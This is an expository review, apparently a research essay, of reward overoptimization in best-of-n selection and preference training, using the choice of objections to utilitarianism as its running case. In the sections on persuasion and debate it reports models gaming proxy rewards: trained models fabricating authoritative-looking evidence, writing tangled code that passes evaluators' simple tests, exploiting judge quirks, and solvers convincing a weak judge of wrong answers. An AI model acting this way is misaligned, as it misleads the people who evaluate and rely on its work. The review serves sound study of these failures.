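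Spot checks of the base distribution give little warning. Someone who examined 50 random drafts with perfect judgment would find no flawed argument about 60% of the time, and approval would track quality reasonably well among the drafts they saw. If flawed arguments were ten times rarer, expected quality would peak later, at around 70 drafts. If they had a quality of 0 instead of −2, selection would eventually be useless but not harmful. In general, as the number of drafts grows, the chosen argument's quality approaches that of the highest-scoring drafts.

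Quality can also fall without a separate class of deceptive drafts, because good features compete for space. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth examines a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which value depends on several features, the proxy registers only some of them, and resources are finite. In one of his examples, value is the sum of happiness and beauty, and resources allow 4.25 of either one alone or 3.32 of each. Someone who maximizes only happiness gets no beauty, so total value is 4.25. That is a fall from 6 if they started with 3 of each, but a slight rise from 4 if they started with 2 of each. Similarly, vivid examples in a two-page objection can crowd out steps that the argument needs.

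Neth finds Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's general condition for such declines too weak, because it guarantees a decline only if the neglected feature can sink low enough, and also too strong, because it excludes every measure of value with a lower limit, even though declines can happen under those measures too. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model also describes a search that reaches the limits of what is feasible. But sixty-four drafts may all fall well short of those limits, and a draft that doesn't yet use its two pages well can become both more vivid and more rigorous.

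### When quality has a single peak

Khalaf and colleagues give a general definition of what happens in the 1% example. They consider a setting, such as n, where raising it increases both the average proxy score and the KL distance. Inference-time reward hacking occurs if, above some value of the setting, the average true reward is always lower than at that value, even though the proxy score keeps rising. They call the best value the hacking threshold, which is 11 drafts in the 1% example.

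Their analysis uses the curve r(u), which gives the expected true quality of a draft at approval percentile u. For best-of-n selection, the threshold solves

∫ r(u) (1 + n·log u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

with the integral running from 0 to 1. The left side is the rate at which expected quality changes with n, so the equation finds the point where another draft stops helping. Khalaf and colleagues say that hacking occurs when r(u) rises at the bottom of the approval ranking and falls at the top. If it rises at both ends, quality keeps improving. If it falls at both ends, any selection does harm, and if it falls at the bottom but rises at the top, quality gets worse before it gets better.

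This classification rests on a theorem that quality as a function of n either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, and it is false in that general form. Suppose a draft is good (quality 1) if its approval lies between the 60th and 80th percentiles or between the 99.8th and 99.95th, and bad (quality 0) otherwise. The best of 3 drafts is good 30% of the time, the best of 23 only 4% of the time, and the best of 1,000 about 47% of the time. With still more drafts, the figure falls towards zero. Something like this could happen if most highly polished objections were hollow but a few brilliant ones won higher approval. A single peak is guaranteed if r(u) rises and then falls only once, as it does in the 1% example.

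So if a researcher increases n and sees quality drop, the drop doesn't prove that a much larger n would be worse still. For philosophical arguments, the more basic problem is that nobody knows r(u). Khalaf and colleagues need a set of drafts with true scores to find the threshold. They suggest getting those scores from a stronger reward model or a language model judge, but either would supply another approval score.

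### Guarantees against the worst case

A developer who doesn't know the whole curve might still know how accurate a predictor is on average. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) study what that average accuracy guarantees. They measure the predictor's error by ε², the average squared difference between its score and true quality over the base distribution. They measure loss against a comparison model that writes better drafts than the base model but avoids drafts the base model would almost never write.

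Huang and colleagues' upper bound on the loss has two parts. The first shrinks roughly as 1/n, because more drafts make it likelier that the batch contains a good one. The second grows as √(n·ε²). Best-of-n selection makes no draft more than n times as likely as it was under the base model, so it can raise the predictor's average squared error from ε² to at most n·ε², and taking the square root gives the typical error. They also prove a matching lower bound. For any n above a small minimum, some combination of base model, predictor and true quality gives a loss of at least about √(n·ε²), up to logarithmic factors.

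Suppose the predictor's typical error is 5 points on a 100-point scale. With 64 drafts, the growing term is √64 × 5 = 40 points. The worst case is similar to the 1% example. If the predictor overrates one draft in 64 by 40 points and scores the others perfectly, its typical error is exactly 5 points, and a batch of 64 has a 63% chance of containing an overrated draft.

The lower bound comes from a worst case constructed for a particular n, so it does not imply that the loss from a given predictor will keep growing with √n. In the 1% example, quality stops falling once flawed arguments are chosen almost every time. Still, Huang and colleagues show that even with the best choice of n, the worst-case loss shrinks only as ε^(2/3), whereas a more cautious selection method can achieve a loss proportional to ε. Reducing the predictor's error ε a thousandfold would therefore reduce the worst-case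 loss of best-of-n selection only a hundredfold.

In March 2026, Sriraman and Block (a co-author of the earlier paper) challenged the conclusion that best-of-n selection is inferior. They replace average quality with the win rate, which is the chance that the chosen draft is truly better than a fresh one, with ties counting as half. They also redefine the predictor's error as the share of pairs of drafts it ranks in the wrong order, with partial weight for ties. Developers often train predictors on comparisons between pairs, and it is not obvious that drafts have a meaningful numerical quality beyond their ranking.

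Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-n selection with a well-chosen n is, by this standard, as good as any method that samples drafts and scores them, up to a logarithmic factor. Too large an n still does harm, because their bound on the loss includes a term that grows with n times the pairwise error. They therefore propose a variant that limits how strongly it favours any draft.

The two results differ mainly in how much weight they give to very bad arguments. In the 1% example, the win rate peaks at about 73% near 10 drafts and falls below one half just after 60, so the choice of objective hardly matters. If the flawed arguments have a quality of −20 instead of −2, the peak in the win rate barely moves, because every loss counts the same however bad the draft is. But average quality then peaks at 2 drafts and is slightly below zero even there. Win rate is a sensible objective if a flawed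 objection only wastes readers' time. If it might persuade many readers to adopt a mistaken moral theory, the earlier analysis is more relevant because it accounts for the size of the error.

Neither set of guarantees helps much when ratings are as noisy as in the equal-variance case. Approval and quality would then disagree about which draft is better in one pair out of four. With 4 drafts, n times the pairwise error is already 1, the largest possible loss in win rate. Yet if the noise is independent and normal, quality never falls as n grows. The bounds cover the worst case, in which errors occur where they do the most harm, so they give little indication of what happens when errors are spread more evenly.

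### Filtering compared with training

Best-of-n selection is a form of filtering, which some researchers think is safer than training the model on approval. Human writing that looks well reasoned is more often coherent and consistent with known facts, and a model that imitates human writing reproduces this correlation. Filtering for drafts that look well reasoned therefore tends to find coherent ones. Training can instead lead to causal Goodhart, in which it strengthens whatever inside the model makes drafts look well reasoned, whether or not that also makes them coherent.

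A toy model makes the argument precise. A language model has three modules. Module A makes text both true and persuasive, B makes it true only, and C makes it persuasive only. Their outputs a, b and c are independent and normal, and the weights α, β and γ add up to 1:

Truth = αa + βb

Persuasiveness = αa + γc

Filtering does not change the weights, and since module A contributes to both scores, more persuasive drafts are also truer on average. Training for persuasiveness moves all the weight to whichever of A and C is more persuasive on average. If that is C, the truth score drops to zero.

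Suppose the three weights start out equal, each output has a standard deviation of 1, a and b average 1, and c averages 2. An unselected draft then scores 0.67 on truth and 1 on persuasiveness. The most persuasive of 64 drafts scores 1.2 on truth and 2.1 on persuasiveness, while the trained model scores 0 and 2, so filtering is far better here. But if c averaged 4, the trained model would score 4 on persuasiveness, and filtering would need more than a million drafts to match that persuasiveness.

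The result depends on an assumption about what training can change. In the toy model, training can adjust only three weights, but ideal training with a KL penalty reweights whole drafts. It multiplies each draft's base probability by e^(U/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. Drafts with equal approval keep their original proportions, so approval and quality stay correlated, as they do under filtering. In the equal-variance case, half of any gain in approval would be a gain in quality under either method. Any extra causal Goodhart must therefore come from real training falling short of this ideal, for instance because the network cannot represent the reweighted distribution or has learned the ratings imperfectly. That may well happen, but the toy model doesn't show how often.

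Filtering has a clearer advantage when a few scores are absurdly high. For example, a model might be equally likely to write any of a million ordinary sentences, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, or one nonsensical sentence that scores 100,000 by mistake. Choosing the highest-scoring of 100 samples selects the nonsense about once in 10,000 tries. Under the ideal form of training, the penalty has to be very strong to stop the model from writing the nonsense most of the time. At that strength, a sentence that scores 100 becomes only about 1% more likely than one that scores 0, so training achieves almost nothing. Limiting the scores to 100 before training would remove this advantage of filtering.

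Filtering offers no such protection against persuasive flawed arguments that the model already writes fairly often. In the 1% example, the correlation between approval and quality breaks down within the base distribution, and choosing the best of 64 drafts is enough to reach the drafts where this happens. Filtering may have a good reputation partly because people rarely draw enough drafts to reach the approval that training achieves. To match that approval without changing the model, they would have to accept increasingly unusual drafts, where extremal Goodhart is most likely.

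## Experiments in which the true score is known

In theory, the quality of the chosen draft can rise, level off or fall as n grows, depending on where the errors lie. To find out which happens in practice, an experimenter needs a true score for every draft. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model to produce these scores.

### A model in place of the raters

A GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) wrote the drafts in response to ordinary written instructions. The gold score came from a reward model with 6 billion parameters that OpenAI had built earlier from human preferences. This gold model also labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. Gao and colleagues trained predictors with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then ran best-of-n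 selection with each predictor and recorded the winner's gold score, on a scale where the average unselected response scores 0.

Averaged over many instructions, the gold scores followed a simple formula, in which d is the square root of the KL distance:

gold score = d(α − βd)

Here α sets how steeply the gold score rises at first, and β sets how quickly the curve bends down. The curve's slope, α − 2βd, reaches zero at d = α/(2β), where the gold score peaks at α²/(4β). (One caption in the paper mistakenly calls α/(2β) the maximum score.) Inverting the KL formula converts the location of a peak on a plot into a number of drafts. For all but the smallest n, this gives n ≈ e^(KL+1), so a peak at 4 nats would correspond to about e⁵, or 148 drafts.

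Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and they report that the formula predicted the new scores accurately. Many curves could fit the results up to n = 1,000, so this test is good evidence for the formula up to n = 60,000. The formula can't hold indefinitely, because it implies that the gold score falls without limit, which can't happen when quality has a worst possible value.

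The formula also implies that stopping early keeps most of the gain. At half the peak's d, the gain is three quarters of its maximum, so if the peak is at 64 drafts, about 5 are enough to get that much. The decline after the peak is also slow. The gold score returns to its starting level at twice the peak's d, which is four times the peak's KL distance. A curve that peaks at 16 drafts returns to that level at about 4,200 drafts, and one that peaks at 64 does so at about 890,000.

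In the 1% example from the previous section, quality falls much faster after its peak. It peaks at 11 drafts and returns to the base level just after 60, whereas a curve of Gao and colleagues' form with the same peak would return to it at about 1,050. Averaging over questions may explain part of the difference. If quality drops sharply on every question, but at a different n for each, the average will decline gently.

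The gold score was erratic on single questions. In a sample run on the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, at −0.34, and the best of 30,000 was one about potholes, at 0.55. The predictor's score rose throughout, from 0.23 to 0.90 to 0.95. Someone choosing an objection to utilitarianism is also selecting on a single question, and the average over many questions doesn't determine what happens on theirs.

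### What moved the peak

As predictors got larger, β fell smoothly, and the gold score peaked later and higher. More training data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, predictors of every size were barely better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons made almost no difference, while training on 8,000 different ones helped considerably.

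Collecting this much data in philosophy would take a lot of rater time. If a rater needs 5 to 15 minutes per critique, as in the work of Cooper and colleagues, comparing two takes 10 to 30 minutes. Two thousand comparisons would then take between 330 and 1,000 hours, and 90,000 would take between 15,000 and 45,000. A predictor built on a newer language model might need fewer comparisons, since it would handle arguments better from the start than a GPT-3 model did.

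The gold score peaked at almost the same KL distance, and so at almost the same n, whether the writing model had 1.2 billion or 6 billion parameters. The gap between the predictor's score and the gold score was also nearly the same. The larger model wrote better responses before selection and gained less from it. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes. If the result holds more widely, a researcher who switches to a better drafting model will get better objections but should not draw more of them.

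Similar curves appear when developers train on preferences instead of selecting drafts. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) examines methods that train a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected summaries, with no separate predictor. The share of the models' summaries that GPT-4 preferred to human-written ones rose and then fell as the models moved further from their starting point. In many runs it peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. The smallest model (1 billion parameters) began to decline almost at once, while the largest (6.9 billion) was less prone to decline. GPT-4's preference is also an approval score, so this experiment shares the main weakness of the original.

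The size of the judge mattered in an experiment with a more reliable measure of correctness. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes training a model to write code, using another model's verdicts as the reward, and then running the code to see whether it worked. With a judge of 4 billion parameters, real performance peaked early and then declined while the judge's scores kept rising. With a judge of 30 billion, real performance ended at 0.869, close to the 0.884 reached by training on the actual test results. Each result comes from a single run.

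### What α and β might mean

If the noise were independent and normal, the gold score and the predictor's score would both rise linearly with d, the gold score less steeply, and β would be zero. Gao and colleagues therefore measure regressional Goodhart by how far α falls below the slope of the predictor's score. They attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart, because stronger selection picks responses unlike those the predictor was trained on. If so, β shrinks in larger predictors because they score unfamiliar responses more accurately.

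The reading is plausible, but nobody tested it separately. Errors among ordinary drafts can also bend the curve if they depend on quality, as in the 1% example. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) simulated predictors with normally distributed errors that were largest for the worst drafts. In some of these simulations, the winner's quality rose, then fell, and ended up below that of a random draft. One of the failing predictors still had a ranking accuracy of 0.83, which would look respectable in a standard test. A positive β therefore shows that the errors are worse than independent normal noise, but it doesn't identify what makes them worse.

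### What the gold score leaves out

Gao and colleagues concede that their experiment leaves out the mismatch between labels and what people actually want. This mismatch includes raters choosing an answer that only appears to be what they wanted, and more philosophical difficulties about what people's intentions are.

For example, on the riddle, the gold model rated the sentence about potholes slightly above the right answer, "A sponge". The experiment therefore counts the choice from 30,000 drafts as an improvement, although a person who knew the answer would call it a mistake.

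The gold model stands in for the panel, but for objections to utilitarianism the main question is whether the panel is right. The measured curve can't be used to estimate how many drafts it takes before the panel starts approving of persuasive but flawed arguments. That number could be smaller or larger than the n at which the gold score peaks. Gao and colleagues also warn that their synthetic set-up may not carry over to real raters, because reward models can share errors. If the predictor and the gold model make the same mistakes, the gold score will stay high where human approval would already have dropped.

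### Answers that can be checked

In mathematics and programming problems, a computer can determine the true score by comparing an answer with the known solution or running the code. The true score therefore doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, which avoids the mismatch between labels and what people want. A reward model still provides the scores used to select the answer.

Declines are less common in these experiments than the original curves suggest. Gui and colleagues examined public collections with 32 responses to each question, covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction-following and code. Among 65 combinations of task and reward model, failures at the top of the ranking were rare, and all occurred in code. They also used a model to generate 256 answers to each of several hundred mathematics problems and scored the answers with four reward models. When the reward models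 were given both the question and the answer, no curve showed a statistically supported decline.

One clear decline appeared when a reward model was given only the answers to competition problems, without the questions. The share of correct choices peaked when the model chose among 4 answers (a KL distance of 0.64 nats) and was 6 percentage points lower at 256 (4.5 nats). Answers in the top 1% by score were correct less often than the average answer. But the decline disappeared when Gui and colleagues put a masked question in place of the real one. The masked question added no information about the problem, so the odd input format probably caused the decline, not the missing information. It would be easy to introduce a fault like this by accident, for instance by sending objections to a predictor without the text they respond to.

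A curve that rises up to 256 drafts may still fall with more drafts. If the only bad drafts are the top thousandth by score, the highest-scoring of 64 drafts will be bad about 6% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 about 63% of the time. Gui and colleagues therefore advise against extending a rising curve beyond the number of drafts tested.

In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) used much larger collections, with 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a writing model. The problems came from school and competition mathematics, formal proofs and programming contests. Some of their curves rose, some levelled off and some fell. Declines were particularly frequent with one of the six reward models.

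Their explanation is that the best right answer competes with the best wrong one. Suppose that the scores of right answers are normal with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers normal with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. If right answers score higher on average, selection helps at first. If the scores of wrong answers are more spread out, the highest scores eventually belong to wrong answers, and accuracy falls. Yano and colleagues estimate that the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at around

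n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²]

n* is extremely sensitive to the difference in spread between right and wrong answers' scores. If right answers score 1 point higher on average, with a standard deviation of 1, then n* is about 7 when wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, about 260 when it is 1.3, and about 270,000 when it is 1.2. If it is 1.3 and half of all answers are right, a direct calculation shows that accuracy peaks at 71% near 20 drafts and is down to 64% at 260, so n* is not the best number to draw.

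In the real data, right answers did have higher average scores, and with most of the reward models the scores of wrong answers were more spread out. The same could easily be true of philosophical arguments. A panel may rate sound objections similarly, whereas flawed ones include both obvious blunders and fallacies that take skill to detect. This is a conjecture, since Yano and colleagues leave open-ended tasks to future work. Testing it would require knowing which arguments are flawed.

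### When the check is a yes or a no

A panel could also simply accept or reject each objection. Errors in these verdicts limit the gains from selection, but they needn't cause a decline. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports a test on 512 school mathematics questions with 32 answers each. About 21% of single answers were right. Selection with a perfect checker raised this to 77%, the share of questions with at least one right answer among the 32. The figure fell to 53% when 10% of the verdicts were reversed at random, and to 29% when 30% were reversed. A checker that looked only at the format of the answer did no better than a coin toss.

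A 10% error rate causes a steep loss because few answers were right to begin with. If every question were equally hard, the checker would accept 19 right answers and 8 wrong ones out of every 100, so about 70% of accepted answers would be right. On hard questions, where right answers are scarcer, the share is lower. More drafts make it more likely that at least one passes, but they don't change the fraction of passing answers that are right. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives the general result that with few drafts, an imperfect checker works almost as well as a perfect one, but with many drafts, the checker's errors limit performance.

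The number of attempts needed to find a passing answer is also evidence about whether that answer is right. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 2% of wrong ones. If 10% of the answers to a question pass, about 18% of the passing answers are wrong. If only 2.5% pass, about 80% are wrong. For *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts rechecked mathematical answers that had passed an automatic test, and found more false passes on problems where the first pass had taken more attempts. Judge models doing the same check underestimated the number of false passes. A researcher should therefore be more suspicious of an objection that convinces the panel after 900 failures than of one that convinces it on the third attempt.

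### Choosing a robot's next movement

Experiments on robots let researchers control the errors in scoring. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a model propose up to 75 short movements at a time for a simulated robot arm. A second simulator predicted the outcome of each movement, scored it for safety and progress, and picked the movement with the highest score. They deliberately made this second simulator faulty. It either had objects in the wrong positions, typically by about 10 centimetres in each direction, or modelled the arm as responding too weakly or too strongly. They then rescored the chosen movements without the fault.

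On average across 60 tasks, selection with faulty predictions still helped. The robot finished safely in 43.8% of attempts without selection, in 47.0% when it used faulty predictions to choose from 75 movements, and in 49.8% when the predictions were accurate. But the faulty predictions removed most of the safety benefit. Selection with accurate predictions cut the share of attempts with a safety violation from 10.3% to 4.5%, while selection with faulty ones cut it only to 9.1%.

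Some groups of tasks did get worse. In one group involving simulated human hands, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. Khattar and colleagues picked out such groups after seeing the results, so they show that this can happen but not how often. The predicted score also fell in the simulated-hands group. A frying-pan task is a clearer case of a proxy rising while the true score drops. Between 5 and 75 candidates, its predicted score rose from 0.12 to 0.20 while its accurate score fell from just above zero to just below it.

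Khattar and colleagues examined individual decisions for which 75 candidate movements had been saved, and applied a rule that rejected every movement with a predicted violation. The rule picked an unsafe movement 95 times when choosing among the first 5 candidates and 161 times when choosing among all 75. None of these unsafe movements had a predicted violation, so a filter that relies on the same faulty predictions cannot remove them.

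Khattar and colleagues also tried softer selection, which Khalaf and colleagues had studied in language models. The robot drew one of the 75 candidates at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be drawn, instead of always taking the top one. A setting β (unrelated to the β in the gold-score formula) controlled how strongly the scores affected the draw.

| Fault in the predictions | Safe completion, top candidate | Safe completion, softer selection | Violations, top candidate | Violations, softer selection |
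|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm too weak (β = 16) | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm too strong (β = 8) | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Object positions (β = 2) | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

Very soft selection lost most of the benefit, and no single setting was best for every fault and both measures. The gains are encouraging but small. Each figure comes from 600 attempts, so chance could explain a difference of four points, and the table shows favourable settings out of the four that Khattar and colleagues tried. Two of the softer results exceed the 49.8% that the robot achieved when it took the top candidate under accurate predictions. Chance may explain this too, but another possible reason is that the accurate score is also a proxy, since it looks only five control steps ahead.

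### Planted errors in research reports

Open-ended writing has no agreed correct score, but an experimenter who damages a text on purpose knows which version is better. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) did this with the work of AI research agents, which search for sources and write long reports. They inserted a single fault, such as an invented finding or a citation that doesn't support its claim, into a report or the record of the research behind it. Two human annotators checked that the fault was there. Fourteen language models then scored both versions, and a model succeeded if it scored the original strictly higher.

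The best judge succeeded on 47.5% of the damaged reports. On the records, the best results were 45.7% for faults in reasoning and 54.5% for faults in the use of tools. These figures aren't directly comparable to a coin toss, because a tie counts as a failure and a judge that misses a small fault will often give both versions the same score. Still, the judges overlooked a large share of the faults that people had confirmed.

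Judges did worse when they had to pick the original from a set with four to seven damaged versions than when they compared it with just one. The drop was largest for the research records and smaller for the finished reports. It shows that accuracy on pairs, the usual test of a judge, overstates how well the same judge will do at best-of-n selection. Some of the drop was inevitable, since an original that scores higher than all the damaged versions must also score higher than each one separately, so the result isn't evidence that a larger choice confuses judges. Wang and colleagues did not vary the number of candidates systematically, so their study doesn't show how results change with that number or whether they peak.

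GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 38% to 55% when it scored the damaged passage instead of the whole report, which gives some support to William_S's proposal to have people judge arguments one step at a time. But judges that saw the whole text were better at noticing when a report had drifted off its topic or reflected only superficially on its findings. An objection to utilitarianism can fail in the same way if every step is correct but the conclusion is about a theory that no utilitarian holds.

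## Experiments on persuading people and judge models

An experimenter needs questions with known answers, and evaluators who don't know those answers, to measure how often evaluators approve of bad arguments and whether optimizing arguments for approval makes this worse.

### One adviser or two opponents

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues asked judges questions about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. Each question came with the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. Language models that had the full story argued for an answer over three rounds. In the debate format, two copies of a model defended opposite answers. In the format the paper calls consultancy, a single model defended one answer, which was the right one half the time. Both formats allowed 900 words of argument in total.

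Khan and colleagues used best-of-n selection to make arguments more persuasive. A model wrote n versions of an argument, and a second model, which hadn't read the story either, kept the one it predicted the judge would find most convincing. They tried values of n up to 32 and used 16 for their main comparison. The strongest model's arguments stopped getting more persuasive beyond 16, though the test at 32 also made the drafts more random.

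| Judge | No help | Lone adviser, best of 16 | Debate, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% correct | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% correct | 78% | 88% |

The judge model chose the right answer more often as debaters became more persuasive, but less often as advisers did. Selection helped advisers arguing for the wrong answer more than those arguing for the right one. Khan and colleagues suggest that earlier training on human feedback had already made the models good at defending right answers but poor at defending wrong ones, so selection had more room to improve arguments for wrong answers.

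These trends come from model judges. Human judges saw only best-of-16 arguments, so their results show that debate beat the lone adviser at n = 16, but not how human accuracy changes with n.

Part of the adviser's harmful effect is simple arithmetic. Let a be the share of right answers that the judge accepts from an adviser, and b the share of wrong answers. Since the adviser is right half the time, the judge's accuracy is

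½ + (a − b)/2

Persuasion does not reduce accuracy if it raises the judge's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers equally. But once the judge accepts nearly every right answer, more persuasion mainly leads the judge to accept more wrong ones. If half of the proposed answers are right, a judge who accepts 90% of them can be correct at most 60% of the time. In a debate, accepting one answer means rejecting the other, so a general willingness to agree cannot lower accuracy in this way. The verdict depends on which side is more convincing, and in these debates selection helped the side with the right answer more.

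When Khan and colleagues took the majority of several verdicts from the same judge model, accuracy rose by 4 percentage points in debates but fell by up to half a point with a lone adviser, so extra votes did not make up for the lack of an opponent. Repeated votes cancel out random errors, but if the same argument tends to mislead the judge every time, they make that mistake more consistent.

### What the opponent adds

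In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) used similar questions but trained a small model instead of selecting among its drafts. The model debated copies of itself, and training made it more likely to produce the speeches that had convinced a judge model. Its win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 points. They also trained a lone adviser, which convinced the judge 36% of the time at first and about half the time by the end. The judge's accuracy showed no clear trend as the adviser became more convincing. The study therefore supports the claim that better debaters help a judge, but it doesn't replicate the finding that better advisers do harm.

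The judges probably explain much of the difference. Arnesen and colleagues note that the judge in the earlier study agreed with the strongest advisers more than 90% of the time, which by the arithmetic above limits its accuracy to 60% regardless of the arguments. They had retrained their own judge on human verdicts to remove this bias. A panel that tends to approve any well-written objection to utilitarianism would be more like the earlier judge.

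They also separated the benefits of an opponent by showing the judge the same material in different ways:

- With a single adviser, the judge was right 68% of the time.
- When it scored an adviser for each answer separately and they combined the scores, accuracy was 72%.
- When it read both advisers' speeches side by side, accuracy was 75%.
- When it read a debate, in which each side could respond to the other, accuracy was 77%.

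One-round debates, in which neither side could reply, led to verdicts as accurate as those from two-round debates. Most of the nine-point gap therefore came from hearing the other side, and little of it from rebuttal. If this holds elsewhere, a researcher could get much of the benefit by having the panel read the best case for utilitarianism and the best objection to it, without rebuttals.

Having an opponent also affected what the models learned. Trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as untrained ones. Trained advisers repeated themselves more and quoted less, although the drop in quoting was barely significant. Arnesen and colleagues then showed the arguments to a different judge model. Its verdicts on the different debaters correlated almost perfectly with the first judge's (0.98), but its verdicts on the advisers correlated much less (0.51). Much of the advisers'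 progress therefore seems to have come from exploiting one judge's quirks. That is a failure in the link from predictor to approval, and a human panel might not have been fooled.

### When training wins approval for wrong answers

Language models fooled human evaluators in a study by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. The pressure again came from training, this time by reinforcement learning. One model answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer, with the passage available, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run. They earned more for correct verdicts.

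Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways. One used a task-specific predictor built from human verdicts that Khan and colleagues had collected on such questions. The other used a general predictor built from the preferences of visitors to a public site that compares chatbots. For programming, they rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

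| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs approved, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training barely improved correctness in any of the three cases. After training with the task-specific reward, evaluators made more errors than they would have by guessing at random.

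The table also shows roughly where the extra approval came from. The approval rate counts every output that evaluators accept, right or wrong. The error rate counts the wrong outputs they accept and the right ones they reject. If correctness stays the same, the increase in wrong outputs accepted, as a share of all outputs, is half the sum of the rises in approval and error rate. That is about 11 points for the task-specific reward, 8 for the general reward and 14 for programming, so nearly all of the extra approval went to wrong outputs. With the task-specific reward, the increase is larger than the total rise in approval, so evaluators must also have accepted fewer right answers than before. The slight improvements in correctness would lower these estimates a little.

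After training, the reading model made up evidence that looked more authoritative and defended wrong answers more consistently. Before training, it sometimes began by arguing for one answer and ended by arguing for the other, which evaluators easily noticed. The trained programming model wrote tangled programs that still passed the evaluators' own tests. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

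These results come from training, so they don't show how many drafts best-of-n selection would need to do similar damage. Training can strengthen habits that selection would only pick out when they happened to appear. The time limit probably mattered too, since three minutes is short for a passage of about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). Still, the evaluators had the evidence in front of them and a financial reason to look for mistakes.

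### A later test with stronger models

Wen and colleagues' models were small even by 2024 standards. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a much more capable model, of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, on competition-style mathematics. A weaker model judged whether each solution's final answer was right. In the basic version, the judge saw only the solution, and reinforcement learning rewarded the solver for convincing the judge. The reward kept rising while the solver's accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge's verdicts corresponded less closely to whether the answers were right.

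In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that argued against each solution, and its reward rose when the solver's fell. The judge then remained reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training used the real answers. The two-point gain from adding a critic is small, but Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. Similarly, a researcher using best-of-n to select objections to utilitarianism has no answer key to show when n is too large.

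In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also kept the critic from explaining difficult points properly. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which solvers became more accurate but critics learned to win with spurious objections. They also report that Gould and colleagues, who used best-of-n selection as a stand-in for training, found that adding a critic improved accuracy, whereas optimizing the critic added little. The newer work therefore supports adding a critic, but not the assumption that a more persuasive critic always helps.

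### Selecting replies that change minds

The most direct evidence on selection with human audiences comes from politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a chatbot, and the researchers compared the results with those of a control group. The statements have no agreed correct answer, but many of the claims that chatbots make in support of them can be checked. A model with web access checked 466,769 such claims, and on a sample its accuracy ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

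To select replies, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a predictor on 56,283 earlier conversations to estimate how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote 12 candidate replies (20 in the third experiment), and the predictor chose one. The researchers also tested changing the chatbot's prompt and fine-tuning it to imitate about 9,000 persuasive conversations.

| Change to the chatbot | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of claims that were accurate (points) |
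|---|---|---|
| Best-of-12 selection, open Llama models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Fine-tuning, open Llama models | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Prompt to argue with facts and evidence | +2.3 (average over models) | −16 (GPT-4o of March 2025) |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |

The persuasion figure for the prompt is relative to a plain instruction to be persuasive, and the accuracy figure is relative to all the other prompts. The last row reflects changes OpenAI made in its own training. Selection made the chatbots more persuasive and less accurate, but it reduced accuracy much less than prompting or OpenAI's changes did. Fine-tuning on persuasive examples made claims more accurate without a clear gain in persuasion, so optimizing for persuasion doesn't always reduce accuracy.

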